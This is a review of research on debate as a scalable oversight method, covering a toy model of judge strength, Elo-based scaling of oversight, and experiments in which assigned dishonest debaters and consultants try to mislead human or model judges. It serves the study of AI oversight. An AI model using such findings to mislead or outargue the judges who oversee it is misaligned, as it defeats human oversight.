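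The paper's main theorem is that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge can't do much better than that. For a million-bit input, the minimum is about 20 bits. So a judge that can read very little could still be above the threshold, as long as it reads those few bits correctly. The theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know whether it holds without that assumption. They also leave open what happens if the judge is a language model, whose inner workings the debaters can't follow as they could a circuit's.

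Other work from 2026 also aims to use less human judgment. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the search for debate protocols that need human input only a few times, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with one prover instead of two debaters.

### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

Asking more people averages out random mistakes, but not mistakes that everyone makes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a partial remedy. Suppose people are wrong about at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which. The protocol lets Bob overrule the human answer on any questions he chooses, up to 1% of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only when she has an argument that doesn't depend on any particular 1% of answers. When the judge's error rate is lower, Bob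 can overrule fewer answers, so more true claims can win. Under this protocol, accuracy rises with judge strength, measured as the share of questions the judge gets right.

A judge who is wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask may be wrong about far more of those that trained debaters bring to it. If the dishonest side benefits from the judge's blind spots, debates may repeatedly end up on questions the judge gets wrong. The judge's score on an ordinary test is then a poor guide to its strength in a debate. One commenter also argued that the questions relevant to a particular dispute may be such a tiny fraction of all questions that Bob can overrule the answer to every one of them, leaving Alice unable to prove anything. The same commenter asked how anyone would measure the error rate on questions whose answers nobody knows. The reply was that developers could pay for more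 careful answers to some of them, or raise the allowance until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little.

Zhang and colleagues account for the judge's mistakes in their analysis. A human judge reviews a single AI model's claim through a series of small checks and accepts it after enough of them pass. More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but each one also gives the judge another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the model answers every question adequately and the judge performs each check correctly 95% of the time, the chance of accepting a true claim after five checks is at least 77%. With 99% reliability, it is at least 95%. Dividing a review into smaller checks therefore helps only if each check is sufficiently easier than checking everything at once.

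### A toy model

The following model only illustrates how a protocol could help middling judges most. Each argument has n steps. Half of all arguments are sound, and the rest have one flawed step. Judge strength is c, the probability that the judge follows any given step. If the judge fails to follow a step, it guesses at random whether the argument is sound.

If one consultant presents the argument, the judge has to follow all n steps. It does so with probability cⁿ and guesses otherwise, so its accuracy is cⁿ + ½(1 − cⁿ), or ½ + ½cⁿ. In a debate, an opponent points to the flawed step if there is one, and to some other step if there isn't. The judge has to follow only that step, which gives an accuracy of ½ + ½c. The protocol gain from debate over the one-sided argument is then

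G(c) = ½(c − cⁿ)

For an argument of ten steps, the results are:

| Chance of following a step | One-sided argument | Debate | Gain | Gain if the opponent finds half the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.77 | 53.7% | 88.5% | 34.8 | 15.6 |
| 0.95 | 79.9% | 97.5% | 17.6 | −6.2 |
| 0.99 | 95.2% | 99.5% | 4.3 | −20.5 |

For a ten-step argument, debate helps more as judges get stronger until they can follow about 77% of steps, and then it helps less. A weak judge can't follow even the disputed step, and a very strong one can follow the whole argument without help. The peak rises with the length of the argument, from 50% for two steps to about 95% for 100. A judge who follows 99% of steps gains only 4 points from debate when arguments have ten steps, but 31 points when they have 100. A judge who no longer needs debate on today's tasks might therefore need it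 again on harder ones.

The most important assumption is that the opponent finds the flaw. Suppose it does so only with probability f, and otherwise challenges a sound step. A judge who follows that step sees nothing wrong with it and accepts the flawed argument. Accuracy under debate falls to ½ + ½cf, and the gain becomes ½(cf − cⁿ). The last column of the table shows results for f = ½. The largest gain is 16 points, for a judge at about 0.72, and debate makes judges above about 0.93 less accurate. These judges would have caught many flaws by reading the whole argument, but in the debate they look only at the step the opponent chose. In practice, a strong judge could ignore the opponent and check everything, which would avoid most of the harm.

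The model also assumes that all steps are equally hard for the judge, but a dishonest debater would try to put the flaw where the judge is weakest. If a judge follows nine steps with probability 0.99 each but the disputed one with probability only 0.2, its accuracy is 59.1% with the one-sided argument and 60% with debate, a gain of less than one percentage point.

Finally, the toy model predicts a peak only because its baseline is a form of assigned consultancy, and strong judges can make good use of the one-sided argument too. If the baseline were instead a judge who answers alone and can only guess, the gain from debate would be ½c, which rises with c over the whole range.

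### General capability and skill at judging

In the toy model, c improves smoothly, but a more capable model isn't always a better judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model skill at an oversight task as flat at first, then rising, then flat again. They express both general capability and skill at the task as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If g is a model's general rating, its rating at the task is

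- E₁ if g is below a lower limit g₁, where the model can't do the task
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between the two limits, where α is the rate at which capability turns into skill
- E₂ if g is above an upper limit g₂, where there is nothing left to improve

The chance that the overseer succeeds depends on the gap between its rating at the task, E_G, and its adversary's, E_H:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

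The overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal and a 91% chance when its rating is 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues found all three phases in a simple counting game in which programs written by language models played against each other.

In their debate experiment, the judge is the overseer and the debaters, who argue for three rounds, are the adversary. The researchers measured general capability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The ratings ranged from 1103 for a small Llama model to 1377 for the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the fitted line for judges rose with general capability, while the line for debaters was almost flat. Two other sets of questions showed a similar pattern. On the fourth, BoolQ, both lines were mostly flat.

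Engels and colleagues find this promising, because stronger judges did better and more capable debaters weren't harder to judge. The flat trend for debaters may only mean that the effects cancel out when both sides become more persuasive. This result doesn't show that a judge could resist a very persuasive model arguing without an equal opponent. Each set also had only 20 questions, so the slopes could partly reflect which questions it included.

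They then used the fitted lines to estimate the success of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. When the final model is 400 points above the first judge, debate succeeds an estimated 51.7% of the time, compared with 9% to 14% for the three other games they studied. Debate's lead is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who chooses at random wins half of all debates, while random players almost never win the other games. A 400-point gap is also wider than the 274-point range of the models tested, so the estimate assumes that the lines continue straight beyond that range, without reaching a plateau.

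In the model from *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the judge's ability to resist deception limits debate. If the debaters' rating stays the same, accuracy under debate depends only on the judge, and stops improving once the judge reaches its upper plateau.

None of this shows how the protocol gain changes, because Engels and colleagues describe no baseline in which the same judges answer without a debate. The rising line could mean that better judges make better use of debates, or that they know more of the answers.

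The plateaus do suggest what the gain might look like. Suppose that accuracy under debate starts to rise at a general rating of 1100 and levels off at 1400, and that accuracy when answering alone does the same 100 points later. Suppose also that each point of general rating adds one point of skill in both cases. These numbers are invented:

| Judge's general rating | Debate | Direct answering | Gain |
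|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1200 | 64% | 50% | 14 |
| 1300 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| 1400 | 85% | 76% | 9 |
| 1500 | 85% | 85% | 0 |

As the judge gets stronger, the gain from debate rises, then falls to zero, although the judge's accuracy never falls, with or without debate. The lower threshold is where the judge begins to understand debates, and the upper one is where it does as well without them. If debate had a higher ceiling than direct answering, the gain would level off above zero and there would be no upper threshold. An experiment that tested only judges rated 1200 to 1400 would find that judge strength and debate are substitutes, and would miss both thresholds.

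## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Only experiments can show where real judges fall on these curves. The earliest kind hides a story from the judge, and most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers chose old science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) each, which few judges would know. For each question they kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting, and assigned one to each debater. The judge sees the question, the arguments and any passages the debaters quote, with exact quotations marked as verified.

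One of Khan and colleagues' debates is about what a story's narrator thinks of Gorb, a man who says he comes from another planet. A judge who hasn't read the story can only guess. Then a debater quotes the narrator: "I wasn't buying it, even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually." The judge could not have learned this by reasoning alone. But a debater who wanted to show that the narrator admires Gorb could quote only the words about his cleverness, and those would match the story too. A judge in a consultancy might never see the rest of the sentence, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it.

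A stronger judge may learn more from such a debate because it is better at noticing what a quotation leaves out and whether it is relevant to the question. Without the debaters, even a very strong judge does little better than guessing. Debate's gain over direct answering should therefore rise with judge strength, as in the toy model with a guessing judge as the baseline, at least until the judge, with the debaters' help, does about as well as someone who has read the story.

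Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations matter, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, because lying became easier. It rose well above its usual level when they could quote but not argue. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the evidence, while the freedom to argue helps the debater with the wrong answer. Judges also need some skill to use the verification marks. With the researchers' early prompts, a model judge gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones, and it discounted the unverified ones only after the researchers rewrote its instructions.

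### Human debaters

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested debates on hard reading-comprehension questions, with people writing the arguments. Neither single-turn nor two-turn debate helped people answer the questions (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*; *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*).

Michael and colleagues had more success a year later with debates that could run longer. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round, the judge could ask questions and gave a probability for each answer, then either ended the debate or took a small penalty to continue. In 91% of debates, the judge's initial probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

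Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of assigned consultancies, a 10-point difference (p = 0.04). They saw an average of only 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%, because some questions are ambiguous or have faulty answers. The conditions were not fully parallel, because the researchers added consultancy some months after the debates began.

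When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the gain disappeared. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted. It was also worse at defending wrong answers as a consultant, fooling the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. So debate seems to have a larger advantage over consultancy when the speakers are skilled, but the evidence is weak, because debate's gain was 12 points larger with human experts than with GPT-4, with a standard error of about 8.

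Accuracy varied between judges. The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. Picking out the best judges after seeing their results exaggerates such differences. The paper doesn't break down consultancy accuracy by judge, so we can't tell whether good judges gained more from debate or were good at judging both debate and consultancy.

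Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of every wrong verdict, often finding more than one. In 38% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. A better judge would have avoided many of these mistakes. But in 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and a judge who can't read the story can't make up for that. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of the wrong verdicts.

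Single-turn debates may have failed in 2022 partly because they stopped too early. But that doesn't easily explain why two-turn debates also failed, and later model judges did best after only one or two rounds.

### The same debates before different judges

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with models and varied the judge. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions, and a second copy without access to the story picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and had the same total length limit. The model judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B. Each read every debate twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because the order often affected the verdict. The researchers also recruited 30 human judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts well.

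| | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 48% | 60% |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Answering with the story | 92.5% | about 89% |
| Debate's gain over direct answering | 28 | 28 |
| Debate's gain over consultancy | 22 | 10 |

(The paper doesn't name the model behind the first column, but it is probably GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge of the four. The 89% comes from the people who tested QuALITY, and the true figure for these questions is probably higher.)

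The paper gives accuracies for the other three models only in charts, but it does describe the trend. On a set of 400 questions, debate beat consultancy with every model judge. Accuracy under debate rose with the judge's general capability, while accuracy under consultancy hardly changed, so debate's gain over consultancy grew as the judge got stronger.

In an online discussion, one of the researchers described results on a smaller set of 47 questions. Debate beat the baselines easily with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, helped only slightly with Claude 2.1 and had no clear effect with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Forty-seven questions are too few to show that debate stops helping when judges are about as weak as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and on the larger set debate beat consultancy even with the weak judges.

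The design probably exaggerates the trend. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge, selected the arguments that all the judges read, so the debates and consultancies were tailored to persuade it. Khan and colleagues found that selecting arguments for persuasiveness makes judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, and that the improvement in debates is larger when the same model selects and judges. Both effects would increase GPT-4-Turbo's gain from debate more than the other judges'. GPT-4-Turbo also asked the questions in the consultancies. Having a stronger model ask them may have raised the weaker judges' consultancy scores and made their gain from debate look smaller.

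Another test avoids comparing models from different companies by having GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times and taking the majority verdict. This raised its accuracy by 4 points with debate but lowered it by up to half a point with consultancy, so debate's advantage grew by roughly 4 points. If we count repeated voting as a stronger judge, this is further evidence that debate and judge strength are complements. A likely reason is that voting removes occasional errors but not the errors that a one-sided case causes every time.

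As debates got longer, GPT-3.5-Turbo became markedly less accurate after two rounds, even though it had more evidence, while GPT-4-Turbo held steady. Showing the judge a few example debates with the correct answers raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 6 points but had no effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Training did help the weaker model. After Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give the correct answer on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' human debates, it judged about as well as an untrained Claude 2.1. Training it instead to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it worse. A judge can evidently get better at judging debates without being a larger model, but these tests had no consultancy arm, so they don't show how debate's advantage over consultancy changed.

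### Why people gained less over consultancy

People were stronger judges than GPT-4-Turbo by every measure in the table except answering with access to the story. But debate's gain over direct answering was the same for both, and its gain over consultancy was less than half as large for people. If the pattern among the models had extended to people, they would have gained more than GPT-4-Turbo.

The difference comes mostly from consultancy, where people scored 78% and GPT-4-Turbo only 54%, close to the 50% a judge would get by agreeing with every consultant. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran the experiment on 40 questions with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no selection of arguments. The judge agreed with 39 of the 40 consultants who defended the correct answer and 27 of the 40 who defended the wrong one. Its accuracy was therefore 65% (the write-up's average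 of 57.5% is an arithmetic error), compared with 82.5% for debate and 40% for direct answering.

This suggests an explanation for both patterns. The model judges may all have been so credulous that consultancy helped them little, so any improvement in following debates would have appeared as a larger gain from debate. Human judges could often resist a lone consultant, so they had less to gain from hearing an opponent. They also had little room to improve, since their accuracy was 78% with consultancy and the ceiling was about 89%. Debate added 10 of the 11 points available.

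As a share of that remaining gap, debate helped people more. It closed about 91% of the gap between their accuracy with consultancy and their accuracy with the story, compared with 57% for GPT-4-Turbo. If the ceiling for people is 92.5%, as Michael and colleagues estimated for similar questions, the share is still 69%. So in this comparison, debate and judge strength are substitutes when measured in percentage points, but complements when measured by the share of the gap closed. Neither result is firm, because there are only two kinds of judge and they differ in much more than strength. The 60% for people answering directly is especially uncertain because it comes from a separate test with only 24 questions.

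Differences among the 21 people also suggest that debate and judge ability are substitutes. Their accuracy varied less under debate than under consultancy, mainly because some were much better than others at resisting a consultant with the wrong answer. Among models, debate widened the differences. Some of the variation among people is certainly chance, since each person heard only about a dozen consultants defending wrong answers.

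The human judges' mistakes resembled those in the earlier study. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, while inattentive judging contributed to 25%. For judges this good, better debaters would probably help more than better judging. Letting the judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to at least 95%. It also raised accuracy in consultancy, whereas combining GPT-4-Turbo's repeated votes did not, presumably because different people are misled by different things.

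### More persuasive speakers

A judge's strength matters only relative to that of the debaters, and Khan and colleagues varied the debaters more thoroughly than the judge. They made 20 debaters of different skill from four models by changing how many arguments each one wrote before picking the best and, in some cases, by having it revise its argument after criticism. They used a tournament to give each debater an Elo rating for persuasiveness, then had each one argue against a copy of itself on new questions.

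The judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive. A debater was usually more persuasive when it had the correct answer, and this advantage grew with its overall rating. In consultancy, by contrast, as consultants became more persuasive, they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as judge fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models already argue well for the truth because of their training, which leaves them more room to improve at deception.

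The increase under debate held for all three models that judged the tournament: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. People also judged less accurately when weaker models debated. But stronger judges distinguished more sharply between debaters. In one pairing, the best version of GPT-4-Turbo faced a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and each argued both sides of every question. The GPT-4-Turbo debater won 82% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 75% with Claude 2.1 and 70% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. A judge that can recognize better arguments gives a clearer signal for rewarding them.

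Picking the best of up to 32 arguments is a much weaker form of optimization than training a model to win, which Arnesen and colleagues later did on the same reading task. The choice of task also favoured debate. Khan and colleagues settled on hidden stories after debate had failed to help on questions that judges could see in full. Kenton and colleagues (2024) later compared the two kinds of task, using nine tasks in total. Khan and colleagues also doubt that debate would work on hidden stories without verified quotations, because a dishonest debater could invent a different story to fit its answer.

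### Checking facts in imaginary worlds

In an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, the judge could check a limited number of facts itself instead of being given verified quotations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents and 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. The blockade had cut off the country's tin, but it had also cost the country's rival most of its toll revenue and forced the country to learn to smelt iron.

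Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question three times. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Neither judge could read the description, and the smaller one was also less capable than the debaters. After reading the debate, the judge could ask an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model, whether the description supported particular claims. The oracle could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

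| Facts the judge could check | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

When the judges had nothing to check, the larger one was right 98% of the time and the smaller one 81%. Judge strength, measured here by model size, clearly mattered within debate. But the experiment had no consultancy or direct-answering arm, so it doesn't show whether debate helped either judge, or which it helped more. The correct answer in the blockade example contains more specific facts than the wrong one, so a judge might have guessed it without hearing any arguments.

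The dishonest debaters may also have been easy to beat. In the one debate excerpt the experimenter published, the dishonest debater accepts its opponent's figures on iron production and only calls them misleading. It doesn't invent different figures, which is what Khan and colleagues feared a debater would do.

Surprisingly, a little fact-checking made both judges less accurate. With two checks, their error rates each rose by 7.5 percentage points, so the larger judge made five times as many errors and the smaller one about 1.4 times as many. The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but wrongly with them, and found two main causes of the extra errors.

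Misleading replies from the oracle accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes. In these cases, the judge asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle rejected it. For example, the judge once asked whether the text stated that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the group had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The oracle should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no", and the honest debater lost credibility.

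About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes had a different cause. The judge picked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, received a "yes" from the oracle, and concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. Better reasoning should reduce this kind of mistake, but it protects less against wrong replies from the oracle, since even a stronger judge can't read the description to check them.

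The checks came after the debate had ended, which may have made both problems worse. A debater can answer a misleading quotation in the next round, but nobody could tell the judge that a confirmed fact was irrelevant. More checks seemed to help. With five checks, both judges did better than with two, though still worse than with none. With 20, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, but it would have had about a one-in-eight chance of doing so even if its error rate were the same as with five.

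## Debates about questions the judge can see in full

If the judge can read everything the debaters can, the debaters can offer it only reasoning. Suppose a driver covers a road at 60 km/h and returns at 30 km/h, and the judge has to say whether the average speed was 45 km/h or 40 km/h. Many judges would pick 45, halfway between the two speeds. The debater for 40 can ask the judge to imagine that the road is 60 km long. The trip then takes one hour out and two hours back, so the driver covers 120 km in three hours, an average of 40 km/h. The judge can check this calculation even if it would never have thought of choosing a length.

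A judge who would have said 40 anyway gains nothing from the debate and could be talked out of the right answer. The debater for 45 may make the plausible but wrong argument that both speeds deserve equal weight because the two trips are equally long. The driver actually spends twice as long at the lower speed. In the hidden-text experiments, a judge risked little by listening, since its own answer was mostly a guess.

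Let a be the judge's accuracy when answering directly, r the share of its wrong answers that debate corrects, and h the share of its right answers that debate spoils. The protocol gain over direct answering is

G = r(1 − a) − ha

If debate corrects 40% of a judge's wrong answers and turns 10% of the right ones wrong, a judge who guesses between two answers gains 15 percentage points, a judge who is right 70% of the time gains 5, and a judge who is right 90% of the time loses 5. The gain is zero at 80%. But with a stronger judge, debate should also correct more of the wrong answers and spoil fewer of the right ones, which raises the gain. When the text is hidden from the judge, accuracy without debate stays near 50% for every judge, so only this second effect matters. When nothing is hidden, both effects operate, and we can't tell from theory which is larger.

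### Nine tasks and four judges

Khan and colleagues had seen no benefit from debate on questions of this kind, but they reported results only for a judge that was the same model as the debaters. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues put weaker judges in front of strong debaters on nine tasks, with 128 two-answer questions from each:

- Three tasks had a hidden text. They were the QuALITY stories, questions about Wikipedia articles (BoolQ), and very hard science questions (GPQA) for which the debaters could read an expert's explanation.
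- Five "closed" tasks hid nothing. They were GPQA without the explanation, school and college exam questions (MMLU), TruthfulQA, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and logic puzzles (PrOntoQA).
- One task used college-level questions with images (MMMU), which judge and debaters could all see.

Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, writing simultaneously, with up to 150 words per turn. Each debater drafted four versions of every argument, and Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive. In assigned consultancy, Pro 1.5 argued once for each answer and the judge asked it questions.

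The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Judging ability roughly followed general capability. Gemma was the weakest, GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 were about equal, and Pro 1.5 was the strongest, so the four judges cover three levels of strength.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, hidden text | Debate against direct answering, closed tasks |
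|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When the text was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all four, including Gemma, did better when they could read the text than they did with debate. On the closed tasks, the weakest and strongest judges did worse with debate, and those in between gained little or nothing. Only Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images, and its results with debate and with direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

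Debate also beat assigned consultancy on the closed tasks, which nobody had shown before. Kenton and colleagues give the judges' accuracies only in charts and don't say in the text whether this advantage grew or shrank as judges got stronger. The clearest evidence about judge strength therefore comes from the comparison with direct answering.

### Too weak, or too strong?

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, while Pro 1.5 judged debaters no stronger than itself. They therefore consider the two judges between them in strength the most informative about scalable oversight, and conclude that debate helped those judges little or not at all compared with answering directly.

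This reading explains why the judges at the two ends didn't gain accuracy, but not why they lost it. If Gemma had learned nothing from the debates and kept its own answers, its gain would have been zero. To lose accuracy, it must have abandoned right answers. In the extreme case, its verdicts after a debate would be random. Then r and h would both be 50% and the gain would be 50% − a, so the judge would lose its entire advantage over chance. On the hidden-text tasks, Gemma had less knowledge of its own, so random verdicts would have lowered its accuracy less. Both of Gemma's results are therefore consistent with debates simply confusing it.

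The amount of text may have caused the confusion as much as the reasoning did. Three full rounds come to about 900 words. When the researchers added six worked examples to the prompt, Gemma failed to answer after debates on three of the tasks, and they suspected the prompt was too long for it. If length also caused the problem in the main experiment, the lower threshold partly depends on how much text a judge can handle, and a newer small model that copes with long prompts might pass it without being much better at logic.

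Pro 1.5 answered about 84% of the closed questions correctly without help, so for every 16 answers debate could correct, there were 84 it could spoil. Even if debate corrected 30% of the errors, spoiling 6% of the right answers would have cancelled the benefit. This helps explain why debate lowered Pro 1.5's accuracy. A ceiling effect alone could only have reduced the gain to zero, so debate must also have spoiled some right answers. The loss is still a little surprising, because the debaters were copies of Pro 1.5 that could reason in private before writing, whereas the judge had to answer at once. However, one debater in each pair used that reasoning to defend a wrong answer.

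GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence by itself. If debate made no difference to any of four judges, four independent tests would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The results for GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 also barely differ. Their p-values correspond to about 2.1 and 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would usually produce a bigger difference. We also can't rule out a small benefit for Pro 1.0, because a test with 640 closed questions would miss a true gain of 3 points more often than not. A later overview from Google DeepMind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), summarizes the result more negatively, describing debate as not significantly better than asking the weak judge directly when there is no information gap.

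The evidence for the change of sign is stronger. Kenton and colleagues used a 5% significance level when they described these results. If GPT-3.5's gain and Pro 1.5's loss are each significant at that level, the difference between them must be too, because one is positive and the other negative. The same is true of Gemma's loss and GPT-3.5's gain. Debate and judge strength were therefore complements between Gemma, the weakest judge, and GPT-3.5, and substitutes between GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.5, the strongest. No change of scale would reverse either result.

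The experiment can't show that the judge's ability caused the upper reversal. Pro 1.5 was the strongest judge, but it was also the only one as strong as the debaters and the only one that judged debates between copies of itself. Perhaps it would have gained from debates between stronger models. In that case, the upper threshold depends on the gap in ability between debaters and judge, and would rise each time developers built better debaters.

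Another possible explanation is that the judges weren't used to debates. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning favours direct questions. They also found that judges tended to favour an answer because of its position, more so in debates than under the other protocols, which would make sense if the format was unfamiliar. But showing judges six examples brought no significant improvement overall. Unfamiliarity would lower all four judges' scores under debate, so it might be hiding a real benefit for the middle two, but by itself it doesn't explain why only the weakest and the strongest lost.

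All four judges were language models, so these results can't show whether human judges are above the threshold at which debate starts to work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls for experiments with people to find out.

### Where the debates went wrong

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 each from PrOntoQA and TruthfulQA. A PrOntoQA question lists facts and rules, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a statement like "Fae is not herbivorous" follows from them. The two answers are chains of reasoning. The researchers made the false chain by swapping "is" and "is not" in statements from the true one.

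In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error. Often the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge still ruled against that debater. The debate had narrowed the dispute to a step the judge could check, and the judge got that step wrong. Alice wins the prime-counting example in the same way if the judge mistakes 703 for a prime.

The TruthfulQA errors had more varied causes. Six of the 12 questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had chosen an interpretation that suited its answer. In two debates, the honest debater argued badly. The judge made a logical error in one debate and was inattentive in two others, and the last question was impossible to settle without outside information. Even a perfect judge would have got some of these questions wrong. The same problem may affect Engels and colleagues' results, because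 they modelled their debates on this study and also used TruthfulQA.

The judge was at fault in 14 of the 24 debates and the honest debater in only three. When the story was hidden from human judges, Khan and colleagues had traced most of the judges' errors to poor quotations from the honest debater. A better judge can therefore improve debates more when nothing is hidden, at least on logic puzzles, which is a reason to expect debate to help more as judges get stronger. But the same skill would also help the judge solve the puzzles without a debate. The 24 debates were all failures from two tasks, and the analysis doesn't show how many of those questions Pro 1.5 had answered correctly before the debate.

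Rebuttal seems to have added little, since cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to accuracy. In a one-round simultaneous debate, neither side has seen the other's argument, so the judge is in effect hearing from two consultants, one for each side. If three rounds are no better, most of debate's advantage over assigned consultancy must come from hearing both sides rather than from the replies.

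This differs greatly from the theory, in which every reply narrows the dispute. In the second and third rounds, debaters were told to list the flaws in the opponent's case and then to answer the opponent's criticisms, but they did not have to commit to a claim or pick a single step to dispute. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study debate without such formal structure in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

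Judges did no better when they reasoned step by step. Kenton and colleagues' explanation is that weak judges then disregarded the debaters' better reasoning. This could be true of Gemma or GPT-3.5, but it can't be true of Pro 1.5 in the same way, because its debaters reasoned no better than it did. Models since trained to reason at length may well behave differently.

Better debaters didn't help the judge much on closed tasks either. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues had Pro 1.5 judge one-round debates between models ranging from Gemma 7B to Pro 1.5. On hidden-text tasks, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, as Khan and colleagues had found. On closed tasks, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy changed less. Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer, but on closed tasks this advantage didn't clearly grow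 with skill. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge who can see the whole question depends less on what debaters tell it. If so, strong debaters help less and weak debaters do less harm than when the text is hidden.

### When the model picks its own side

In the results so far, the experimenter decided who defended the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues also studied open versions of both protocols, in which one speaker defends Pro 1.5's own answer. That answer was correct for 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the questions with images.

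The first version of these results made open consultancy look worse than it was. A reader pointed out that weak judges would have scored higher by just trusting the consultant. The researchers then found that their code had based the consultant's side on the weak judge's direct answer instead of the consultant's direct answer. After the correction, weak judges did about as well in open consultancy as Pro 1.5 did on its own.

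In the corrected results for closed tasks, the weaker judges were less accurate under open debate than under open consultancy, while Pro 1.5 was about equally accurate under both. Debate's gain over open consultancy therefore rose with judge strength, but only from below zero to about zero. Compared with direct answering, debate's gain was lower for Pro 1.5 than for GPT-3.5.

Both trends come from the same debates, compared against different baselines. A weak judge who defers to an open consultant is about as accurate as Pro 1.5, so the open consultancy baseline hardly depends on the judge. Accuracy under debate rises as judges improve, so debate catches up with open consultancy. Direct answering also improves with the judge, and between GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.5 it improved faster than debate did.

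Accuracy alone also doesn't show what debate was good at. Compared with open consultancy, open debate made judges a bit less likely to agree with the model when it had chosen correctly, but much more likely to notice when it had chosen wrongly. Kenton and colleagues consider the second effect more important for training, because a judge who accepts a model's mistakes will reinforce them.

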